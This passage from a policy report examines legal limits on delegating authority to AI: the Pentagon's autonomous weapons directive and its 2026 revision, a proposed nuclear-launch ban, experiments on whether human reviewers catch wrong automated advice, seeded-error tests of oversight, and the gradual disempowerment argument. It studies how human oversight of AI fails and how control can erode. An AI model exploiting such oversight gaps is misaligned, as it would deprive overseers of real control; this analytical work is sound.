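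The department has no authority over other agencies such as the CIA, so the President or Congress would have to regulate their autonomous weapons. The department could easily limit the waiver, for instance by having it expire after six months unless the usual three officials approve the weapon.

### The 2026 order to update the directive

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on June 5, 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. The defense secretary, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, had 90 days to issue it and must then review the directive every year.

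The memorandum gives little detail about what the update should change. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and respects the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and making AI systems reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which an operator could in principle do after an attack. It mentions neither the senior reviews nor human judgement over the use of force. The department could therefore comply by making a few technical amendments, or it could treat the reviews as an unnecessary barrier and remove them.

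Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to accidental attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in host countries (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). After such an accident, a host government might close its bases or airspace to the United States. Gallego added that a hostile state might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident. His six questions included how the department would prevent friendly fire, whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff working to reduce civilian harm. He also asked about software that recommends targets, which the directive largely does not cover.

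Gallego's argument is useful because it doesn't depend on a moral objection to autonomous weapons. Even a commander who wants as many of them as possible has reason to test them properly. But a single senator can't compel the department to answer.

The update was still pending on July 24, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, urged the department to tighten the existing definitions instead of starting again. The 90-day deadline was September 3. No updated text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available. The department may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex. Congress might know more than the public, because a 2023 law requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.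 The memorandum expressly gives nobody a right to sue if the department is late.

As part of a reorganisation of its drone forces, the department is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and use uncrewed weapons at scale. It wants the command operating by October 1, 2027. Under a November 30 memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), officials are to discuss purchasing powers for the command with Congress by the end of the year. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

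The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 requires the heads of the armed services, special operations and the defence agencies to submit weapons for review. Other commanders mainly have to use weapons as approved. A new command that bought its own weapons would still need approval for them, but the department would have to assign someone there to seek that approval.

### The staff behind the reviews

Three busy officials can't test a weapon themselves, so they rely on other offices for evidence. Two of those offices have been short of staff or money.

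The directive requires reviewers to verify that any weapon with AI will comply with the department's principles and plan for "responsible AI". A division of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office helps the department carry out the plan. In October, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, and by April the department had not completed 29 of the plan's 64 tasks. A council that was supposed to resolve problems with responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority.

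The audit suggests that one of the standards in the weapon reviews is incomplete. If the tools for showing that an AI system is traceable or reliable don't exist yet, reviewers have less to check a new weapon against. But the audit covered AI throughout the department, which had reported 378 uses of it, so it does not show that anyone approved a particular weapon carelessly.

GAO's audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that since August 2025 the AI office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering rather than directly to the deputy secretary. The under secretary also promotes new technology and has one of the three votes before a weapon enters development. The move puts another layer between the AI office and the department's leaders, though there may be good administrative reasons for it. GAO recommended that the office fix its staffing problems and give the council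 defined roles and a regular meeting schedule.

The department's director of operational test and evaluation sets standards for realistic tests and judges whether major weapons have met them. The Pentagon's budget request for the coming year would cut funding for the director's office by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive could become much weaker without any change to its text if few people are left to test the weapons.

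### The Senate committee's attempt to write the standard into law

On June 10, five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The draft would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also make the directive's review process a legal requirement. Two senior Democrats had proposed most of the language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

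The text defines the standard in more detail than the directive does. According to the Arms Control Association, a weapon would have to let humans supervise it, intervene or stop it, and have a fail-safe for manual control. It would also have to record how it selected its targets and give its controllers enough data to monitor it. The department would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. This record would help reviewers learn from earlier weapons, and the target records would help investigators establish why a weapon attacked the wrong thing.

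Read strictly, these requirements could prohibit the third configuration of the loitering munition, which has no radio link during its search, so nobody could supervise it or call it off. But the association reads the text overall as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The department would probably argue that supervision before launch and limits on time and area were enough. A final law would need to settle whether that is enough, or it would carry the directive's undefined phrase into statute.

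Even so, if a statute required the reviews, the President could no longer remove them by memorandum, and the department could waive them only as far as Congress allowed. A future administration might still argue that Congress can't dictate how troops use their weapons because the Constitution makes the President commander in chief. Courts rarely rule on such disputes, so Congress would have to enforce the law largely through hearings and budgets.

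In early December 2026, the Senate committee's standard was not yet law and could still change or be dropped, because the House and Senate have to agree on a single bill. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards. On December 3, the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still considering what the bill should do about AI chips.

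### Nuclear launch

The committee's text would also ban the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Most of the laws in this report allow delegation under certain conditions, but this ban would reserve the decision for people no matter how accurate the software became.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise may be one source of the mistaken belief about Directive 3000.09. In October 2024, a White House framework on AI in national security prohibited US agencies from removing the human in the loop for these actions. The next month, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

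That framework accompanied a presidential memorandum. In NSPM-11, Trump rescinded the memorandum and its "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The White House ordered a replacement policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, and that policy may well contain the same restriction. Congress has also declared, in the defence act for fiscal 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. That declaration of policy is weaker than the prohibition in the committee's text.

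The proposed ban covers only the decision to launch, not the information behind it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that out. If an AI system warned of incoming missiles and recommended a response, a president with ten minutes to choose would legally make the decision but might have no way to check the warning. The 2022 policy was broader in this respect, because it also required a person in the steps that inform the president.

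### Whether a vendor can limit military use

The department increasingly uses commercial AI models, which raises the question of whether the companies that make them can restrict their military use. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

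The directive lets the Defense Department develop an autonomous weapon with only its own officials' approval. Anthropic was asking for a contractual ban, which the department could not have waived without the company's agreement.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

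The government has a serious argument about accountability. Voters can't remove a company's executives, so a company that could disable a weapon during a war would hold public power without answering to the public. The Supreme Court had a related concern in 1936, when it stopped coal producers from regulating their competitors. But a contractual restriction differs from a hidden ability to switch off a weapon, because the government knows about the restriction and can refuse to sign. A developer may also know better than its customer whether a model is reliable enough to select targets.

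Current policy leaves little room for such contracts. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military uses, according to GAO. In NSPM-11, Trump told national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system on which troops depend. Agencies must, to the extent the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can make exceptions for up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The directive is less strict about waiving the review of an autonomous weapon, since it sets no time limit and doesn't require a report.

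A vendor can still decline to sell to the military, which deprives the department of one product. The memorandum tries to reduce the effect by requiring agencies to bring in models from several suppliers. A refusal could delay an autonomous weapon if no rival's model were good enough, but it is unlikely to prevent one for long.

### The UN decision to draft rules

Any wider limit would have to come from an agreement between states. On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a slower, five-year process leading to a nonbinding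 agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

A treaty could address two of Human Rights Watch's objections. It would bind the whole US government, including the CIA, and the deputy secretary of defense could not waive it. But two thirds of the Senate would have to consent before the United States could ratify it. The Geneva talks also work by consensus, so a single government can block a text. A nonbinding agreement would be easier to reach, but it would leave the directive as the main American rule.

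## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct automated advice

Most of the laws described so far depend on a person who can overrule the software. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems to allow this, and a decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the human involvement is meaningful. These rules protect people only if reviewers notice when the software is wrong and mostly accept its output when it is right. Researchers have tested both abilities, and reviewers have often done badly.

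### Green's review of 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None requires an agency to test, before adopting a system, whether its staff can oversee it.

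Green concludes that most of the evidence suggests human reviewers can't reliably correct automated advice. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people have explicit instructions to verify the output. This weakens the case for the part of Article 14 that asks providers to help supervisors "remain aware" of the bias. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

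Green also objects that human oversight puts the blame on the wrong people. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the software's vendors and the police chief blamed the officers. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, since they chose to use the system.

Green therefore proposes that an agency justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before using it. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would need experimental evidence that they can, first from cheap tests with laypeople and then from tests with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, and the agency would keep monitoring its staff once the algorithm was in use. Some decisions would involve people less than they do now, because Green would let a well-tested algorithm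 decide mostly alone where little discretion is needed. The proposal would delay useful systems as well as bad ones, which would hurt people stuck in a backlog of claims. But a laboratory test of reviewers costs much less than the lawsuits in Idaho and Michigan did.

### What people do with a risk score

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen used laypeople to run the kind of test that Green later recommended. They recruited Americans online, 1,156 to assess criminal defendants and 732 to assess loan applicants. Each participant read 40 short profiles based on real cases. They estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again before trial, or how likely each applicant was to default on a loan. Some participants worked unaided, and others saw a model's prediction in one of several formats.

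The researchers scored each estimate by squaring the error and subtracting the result from 1, so a perfect estimate scores 1 and an estimate of 50% scores 0.75.

| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Person without advice | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Person who sees the model's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Person who estimates first, then sees the prediction and can revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

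People made better predictions with the model's advice than without it, but they still did worse than the model alone, so their changes to its predictions made them worse on average. They couldn't tell how accurate the model was. They relied on it more when it performed better, but only in one of ten combinations of task and format.

Participants also responded to the advice differently depending on the defendant's race. When the model rated a defendant as riskier than unaided participants had, the estimates of those who saw its prediction moved about halfway towards it if the defendant was black, but only about an eighth of the way if the defendant was white. This gap shrank by about four fifths when participants made their own estimate before seeing the prediction.

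The participants were laypeople with little skill at the task. About 32% of the defendants in the sample missed court or were arrested again, so someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78, slightly more than the average participant who saw the model's prediction. Participants also had almost no information that the model lacked, apart from the defendants' race and gender. A caseworker who has spoken to a claimant may know something that isn't in the data, and the experiment can't show how well people use such knowledge.

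A risk score can also change a decision without changing the estimate of risk. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court, with or without a score. If seeing the score makes the judge more willing to jail people at that risk, the software has changed detention policy. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) found shifts of this kind among 2,140 laypeople. The scores made participants' predictions more accurate, but also made participants more sensitive to risk when deciding whom to detain, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In a task about government loans for home improvements, participants became more cautious at every level of risk and gave out 8.3% less aid.

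In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. If judges react as these participants did, a judge could give more weight to risk because of the score and still believe they had followed the rule.

### Professionals who distrust the advice and absorb its bias

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people closer to those who would oversee AI systems under the AI Act. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned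 more if they picked people who had done well.

A third of the professionals received no advice. Another third received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those who received advice which system it came from, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

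The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either much. Even when a system graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, which CNIL's guidance also warns about.

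The advice still affected who was chosen. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. Those using the fair system did not, and those using the generic one were biased against women and Italians. People can therefore reject much of a system's advice and still be influenced by its bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

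In follow-up interviews, the professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own sense of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the automated advice. In the experiment, they chose between strangers based on six characteristics, with no manager watching, so they might behave better or worse at work.

Gaudeul and colleagues also point to earlier research on selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice that fits one's existing beliefs. In one pair of experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they tended to accept a prediction of poor performance, whatever its source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Warning reviewers about automation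 bias would do little to prevent this, since it stems from their own prejudice.

### Courts, police and child welfare

In practice, officials have erred both by trusting automated advice too much and by ignoring it. According to Green, London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them to be correct three times as often as they were. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research from Kentucky, where judges at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits. Judges there and in several other places frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. A remedy for one of these errors could worsen the other, since a warning that made police more sceptical might give judges another reason to ignore the tool.

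However, proving that the judges were wrong is hard, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come to court if released, and judges may weigh things that the tool omits. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) sets out a method for a fairer comparison and applies it to a real court, where a judge saw the risk score only in randomly selected cases. Because the selection was random, any systematic difference between the cases with and without a score is an effect of showing the score.

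Child welfare provides the best evidence for human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible neglect or abuse see a score that predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff overrode many of the erroneous scores the tool displayed. Unlike the online participants, they were experienced and had their own information about each case.

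Experience doesn't always enable reviewers to correct wrong automated advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also reports that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Michigan's fraud findings were often wrong even when an employee had played some part in them.

### Language models and agents

In most of these experiments, reviewers received a score or a yes-or-no recommendation, whereas a language model gives its reviewer fluent text, often with reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the standard models of oversight assume a classifier whose output goes to a person, which poorly describes an agent that works through many steps.

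There is less evidence about the newer systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, finds that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled experiments with artificial checking tasks. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who work with a Danish recruitment company, find that few researchers have compared the fairness of people, AI and the two together in hiring. The percentages from older experiments may not apply to a caseworker who supervises an agent, but the two basic difficulties, judging when to trust the system and finding time to check it, are unlikely to be smaller.

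Some designers have adopted the arrangement that worked best for Green and Chen, in which people make their own judgement first. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to evaluate documents. Reviewers must complete their own evaluation before they see the AI's, and the tool then shows the two side by side with the differences marked. This protects reviewers' independence but saves them little time, so an agency that bought AI to clear a backlog might be tempted to switch the feature off.

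A model can also check a person's decisions. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), researchers found that language models flagged some relevant studies that people had wrongly excluded from a literature review. They recommend using models as a second opinion but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how much this helps. A benefits office could similarly have an official decide first, then use software to pick out refusals that deserve another look.

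### Fifty-eight seconds a case

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews research indicating that time pressure and complex tasks may both make people rely more on software. Many automated systems create both conditions. If an office issues 10,000 automated decisions a day and employs 20 reviewers, each reviewer has 500 cases. An eight-hour day without breaks leaves under 58 seconds per case.

The office would need 209 reviewers to spend ten minutes on every case. Its 20 reviewers could properly review 960 cases a day, just under a tenth of the total. If the software were wrong in 5% of cases and the office chose those 960 at random, its reviewers would see about 48 of the day's 500 mistakes.

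Reviewers may not check selectively, even when it makes sense to. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most started by regrading every test and comparing the marks, which is thorough but cancels the time the AI had saved. Participants later suggested concentrating on tests where the AI seemed more likely to be wrong or a mistake would matter most: those with no marks or full marks, those with unusual answers, and those the AI had narrowly failed.

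An office could have officials review the cases that the software rates as least certain. That would miss errors in cases it rates as certain, such as the wages that Michigan's system spread over the wrong months. A random sample, like the one German tax offices must send to officials, would catch some of those errors.

### What an override rate can hide

An agency can most easily measure how often its reviewers override the system. Green notes that European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that decisions are really automated. But very different offices can have the same override rate. In this example, two offices each handle 10,000 cases and override the system in 200.

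| | Accurate system, alert reviewers | Poor system, passive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 180 | 100 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 20 | 100 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 2,000 |

The alert reviewers removed four fifths of the errors, while the passive ones introduced exactly as many errors as they corrected and so did not reduce the total.

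A high override rate is just as ambiguous. Idaho's staff raised most of the care budgets they reviewed, but people were presumably more likely to ask for a review if their budget was too low. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment constantly departed from the advice and lost money by doing so. If a regulator set a minimum override rate, reviewers could meet it by reversing good decisions.

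### Planting errors

An agency can tell the two offices apart by planting errors. It takes closed cases in which experienced officials agree on the right answer, attaches wrong recommendations to some and correct ones to the rest, and mixes them all into the normal queue. The test needs the correct recommendations because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. In the example above, the alert reviewers would catch about 90 of 100 planted errors, and the passive ones about five.

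The same test could help a court assess the hurried loan review discussed under Article 22. The court would learn more from whether the employee noticed that the software had misread an applicant's income than from the override rate.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) offers a careful design for such a test, though its overseers are language models, not people. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommends a restaurant to a user with several requirements. The wrong recommendation breaks exactly one requirement, and the evidence always includes a customer review that reveals this, so missing information can't explain an overseer's failure to catch the error. The researchers varied only how they labelled the evidence and what record of the assistant's procedure they displayed. Such records shifted the overseers' "decision criterion", meaning how readily they approve a recommendation, as distinct from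 how well they tell good recommendations from bad ones. If people react similarly, an agency should test its reviewers with the same screens they use at work, since a neat list of completed steps could influence their approval.

Seeded errors have limits. Reviewers may be more careful if they know a test is under way, so occasional tests will overstate their usual performance, although permanent testing might make the extra care a habit. The agency can plant only the kinds of mistake it has thought of. Where the law gives an official discretion, there may be no single right answer, so the test can cover only facts such as a date or a missing document. A hundred planted errors would measure the alert office's detection rate to within about six percentage points, but 20 reviewers would see only five errors each, too few to judge anyone individually. Someone also has to make sure that no planted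 file produces a real letter.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using cases where the system is known to be wrong for training as well. It also says that overriding the system should not hurt the careers of reviewers whose managers measure how many cases they finish. Otherwise, reviewers might spot an error and still let it through.

### When the system is better than its reviewers

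Human review can become harmful as software improves, even if the reviewers stay the same. Suppose reviewers correct 60% of wrong recommendations and mistakenly reverse 2% of correct ones. If the system is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases, they fix 300 errors and introduce 190, a net reduction of 110. If a new version is wrong in only 1%, they fix 60 errors and introduce 198, a net increase of 138.

Review improves accuracy only when *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *d* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of correct recommendations they reverse. The agency can estimate *d* and *f* from seeded cases. To estimate *e*, it needs people to decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the software's answer.

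An agency in this position could drop routine review and keep people for appeals and unusual cases. In its project on humans in the loop, the German research institute HIIG similarly considers human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly when a case is ambiguous. The agency could also require reviewers who override the software to give a reason it did not take into account, such as a new document or an illness in the family. This would stop them from replacing its prediction with their own. It might also discourage them from correcting ordinary errors, so an agency would want to test the rule before imposing it.

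The kind of error matters as well as the number. If reviewers saw only refusals, the 60 errors they fixed would be wrongful refusals, and the 198 they introduced would be benefits or permits granted to people who did not qualify. A legislature might accept that exchange for asylum, where a wrongful refusal can lead to someone's death, but reject it for parking permits.

Human review also has purposes besides accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability, empathy and the correction of bias. A claimant may reasonably want to explain her circumstances to someone who can respond to them, even if the software would have been right more often. That is a reason to give her a hearing with an official who has the time and authority to change the result. It is much weaker support for having someone approve 500 files a day, because that person never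 hears from her and may still be blamed for a wrong decision.

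## How the limits work when authority passes to AI in small steps

Most legal limits apply to one decision, one system or one statute at a time, so an office can keep handing more authority to AI without breaking any of them. For example, a benefits office can end up with one person approving 500 files a day after a pilot project, a hiring freeze and a few software updates, each of which someone had the authority to approve. No legislature is likely to vote for that arrangement directly.

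### The limits side by side

The last column of the table shows whether a court or regulator applying each limit has to consider what the institution has already delegated.

| Limit | Whom it binds | What triggers it | What it demands | Who can enforce it | Who can waive or change it | Do earlier delegations count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nondelegation doctrine | Congress | A statute that grants power | An intelligible principle | Anyone the resulting rule harms, in court | Nobody can waive it; the Supreme Court can reinterpret it | No |
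| US subdelegation rules | Federal agencies | Passing a power to an outsider | Permission from Congress, or a decision by the agency itself | People harmed, in court | Congress | No |
| Due process | US federal and state bodies | Loss of life, liberty or property | Notice and a hearing, as far as the balance of interests requires | The person affected, in court | People can give up their own hearing; only a new ruling or an amendment changes the right | No |
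| German section 35a | Agencies under the federal Act | A fully automated decision | Legal permission, and no discretion or margin of assessment | The recipient, in court | The federal parliament | No |
| French law of 2018 | Public bodies | A decision based solely on an algorithm | Disclosure, a human appeal, no sensitive data, and an agency that can explain the algorithm | The recipient, by appeal and in court | Parliament, subject to constitutional review | Only changes an algorithm makes to itself |
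| Australian test in *Pintarich* | Federal agencies | An output that no official thought about | A mental process as well as an outward decision | Either side in a dispute, in court | Parliament, through a deeming provision | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Companies and public bodies | A solely automated decision with significant effects | One of three exceptions, plus safeguards | The person affected and data protection authorities | The person, by explicit consent; EU or national lawmakers | No |
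| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | A high-risk purpose | A design that people can oversee, and competent supervisors | National authorities | EU lawmakers | Only linked parts of one system |
| Directive 3000.09 | The US Defense Department | A weapon that selects its own targets | Two senior reviews and "appropriate" human judgement | The department itself | The deputy secretary can waive the reviews; the department can revise the text | Only major changes to the same weapon |

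The Pentagon's directive does the most to catch gradual change, but under it officials compare a weapon only with its own earlier version. If the army fielded 20 kinds of autonomous weapon, each could pass its reviews without anyone having to consider how many targets the weapons together were choosing in place of people. The five per cent threshold in the US food assistance rules has a similar weakness because it applies to each change separately.

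Judges and regulators have good reasons to work case by case. A claimant can show how one decision harmed her, and a court can order a remedy. A complaint that an agency has delegated too much in total is harder to prove, and the right remedy is less obvious.

### One benefits agency over ten years

Suppose a US state's unemployment agency decides 90,000 disputed claims a year with 120 adjudicators. Each adjudicator works 1,600 hours a year and handles 750 claims, so each claim gets just over two hours. The agency automates this work in six steps, and an agency of the same size in an EU country takes the same steps after the AI Act's duties have taken effect.

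In the first year, software begins to collect wage records and employers' replies, which is level one of the five described at the start. No American limit prevents this, since the merit-staff rules reserve only analysis and decisions for staff. In the EU, a tool this simple is usually exempt from the high-risk duties. The software saves the adjudicators time, so neither agency replaces the 20 who leave.

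In year three, the software starts recommending a result. The strictest American rule at this level is the Labor Department's 2021 letter on merit staff. An agency that took the letter literally would stop here, though it might describe the recommendations as information. The department could also withdraw the letter. European law changes more at this step than at any other. The system becomes high-risk, so the provider must build in a way to override it, and the agency must appoint competent supervisors, assess the effects on people's rights and tell claimants about the system. Article 22 doesn't apply as long as the adjudicators really consider each claim.

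By year five, the software writes the whole determination and an adjudicator signs it. Each agency now has 30 adjudicators with 3,000 claims each, or 32 minutes per claim. The AI Act adds no new category of duty, because the system was already high-risk. In the EU, the outcome under Article 22 of the GDPR depends on how the adjudicator uses those 32 minutes, which is probably long enough for a real review of most files. In the US, the signature matters more than the time spent on review. If a private vendor runs the software, the relevant rule is that the government may not confer "unsupervised governmental authority" on a private actor (Congressional Research Service, *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, 2026). A court applying this rule to an AI vendor would probably accept the signature as supervision, given how little the Supreme Court required in the telephone subsidy case.

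In year seven, determinations begin to take effect after five days unless someone objects. Six adjudicators watch the queue and would have 6.4 minutes per claim if they reviewed every one. The 2021 letter clearly forbids this arrangement, and the more tolerant 2012 handbook allowed it only for clear-cut claims. In Europe, Article 22 now covers every significant determination that nobody reviews, so a benefits office would need a law authorising such decisions. Germany already has one in its social code. Where no such law exists, parliament has to pass one. This is the only one of the six steps at which Article 22 may force an elected body to vote.

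The move to level five a year later changes little in law. The software decides alone, and the six adjudicators prepare files for appeals. Due process still applies, as Michigan's agency discovered, but the American agency can satisfy it by writing better letters and holding hearings, while the European agency must still be able to stop the system.

In year ten, the director asks a language model to redraft the regulation that defines a good reason for quitting a job. The model receives ten years of determinations, most of them written by software. A second tool sorts the public's comments on the draft. US agencies are already developing such tools, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. The director reads the draft and signs it.

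This step involves the most authority, because the new definition will affect thousands of claims a year, but the limits written for automated decisions hardly apply to it. Neither Article 22 nor the AI Act's high-risk list covers the drafting of regulations. A claimant in the US could argue that the agency ignored an important comment or adopted an irrational rule. Some state courts apply a stricter nondelegation doctrine than the federal one, but a challenger would have to attack the benefits statute, which has not changed in ten years.

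By then the director has few people left who can judge whether the draft is good. In year one, 120 people could have explained from experience why a worker might quit without warning. None of the limits in the table require the director to consider that loss of experience before signing.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises its hypothesis as a slow erosion of human influence as AI outperforms human experts in more and more connected fields. In the economy, people lose their jobs and their part in decisions. In politics, AI runs an efficient state without democratic participation. This can happen without any AI system seizing power or anyone breaking the law.

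A benefits agency can test only one part of the argument, the claim that an institution can lose control without any unlawful act. The answer depends on what counts as losing control.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment narrowly. People have effective control if they can in practice influence important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements for using AI. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose that influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. Dependence on software or temporary delegation is not enough. By this definition, the agency has not been disempowered, because its director can still order staff to switch the software off.

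But the director might not dare to. Working at the old pace, six adjudicators could decide only 4,500 of the 90,000 claims, so the agency would have to recruit and train 114 more while claimants waited for their money. The agency has the same legal power over the software as in year one but much less practical power. The American agency may well have ignored a Labor Department letter, but the department could have withdrawn that letter at any time, and the German agency could have taken every step lawfully. The example therefore supports the modest claim that lawful steps make control hard to recover, but not the stronger claim that control is gone for good.

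### How lawful steps add up

Under the telephone subsidy ruling, American courts can still consider several delegations together in limited circumstances. The agency's six steps might qualify, since each weakens the same officials' control over the same claims. But a challenger would need a court willing to consider events from years earlier that harmed other people.

An agency that keeps nominal reviewers can postpone the one step that might require a vote. If the European agency cuts its staff from 30 to six but still has a person sign every determination, it formally stays at level three, although each reviewer has only 6.4 minutes per determination. Article 22 might apply, but a regulator would first have to discover the staffing figures and then show that the review was a formality. In the meantime, the agency would have made most of the savings without asking parliament for approval.

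Institutions can often relax the limits that bind them. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI, and the Pentagon is revising its weapons directive under a presidential order that favours speed. Agencies want fewer checks for the same reasons they want automation, so pressure for both is likely to rise together.

In the United States, a grant of power to the President can be especially hard to reverse. Diedrich (2026), in *Delegation Running Ratchet*, discusses a problem that Justices Gorsuch and Barrett raised at the hearing in the tariff case. Congress can delegate a power by a simple majority, but it will probably need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to take the power back, because a president can veto the bill. With every member voting, an override takes 290 votes in the House instead of 218, and 67 in the Senate instead of 51. A president with statutory authority to automate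 a benefits programme could therefore keep it even if most members of Congress later wanted to revoke it.

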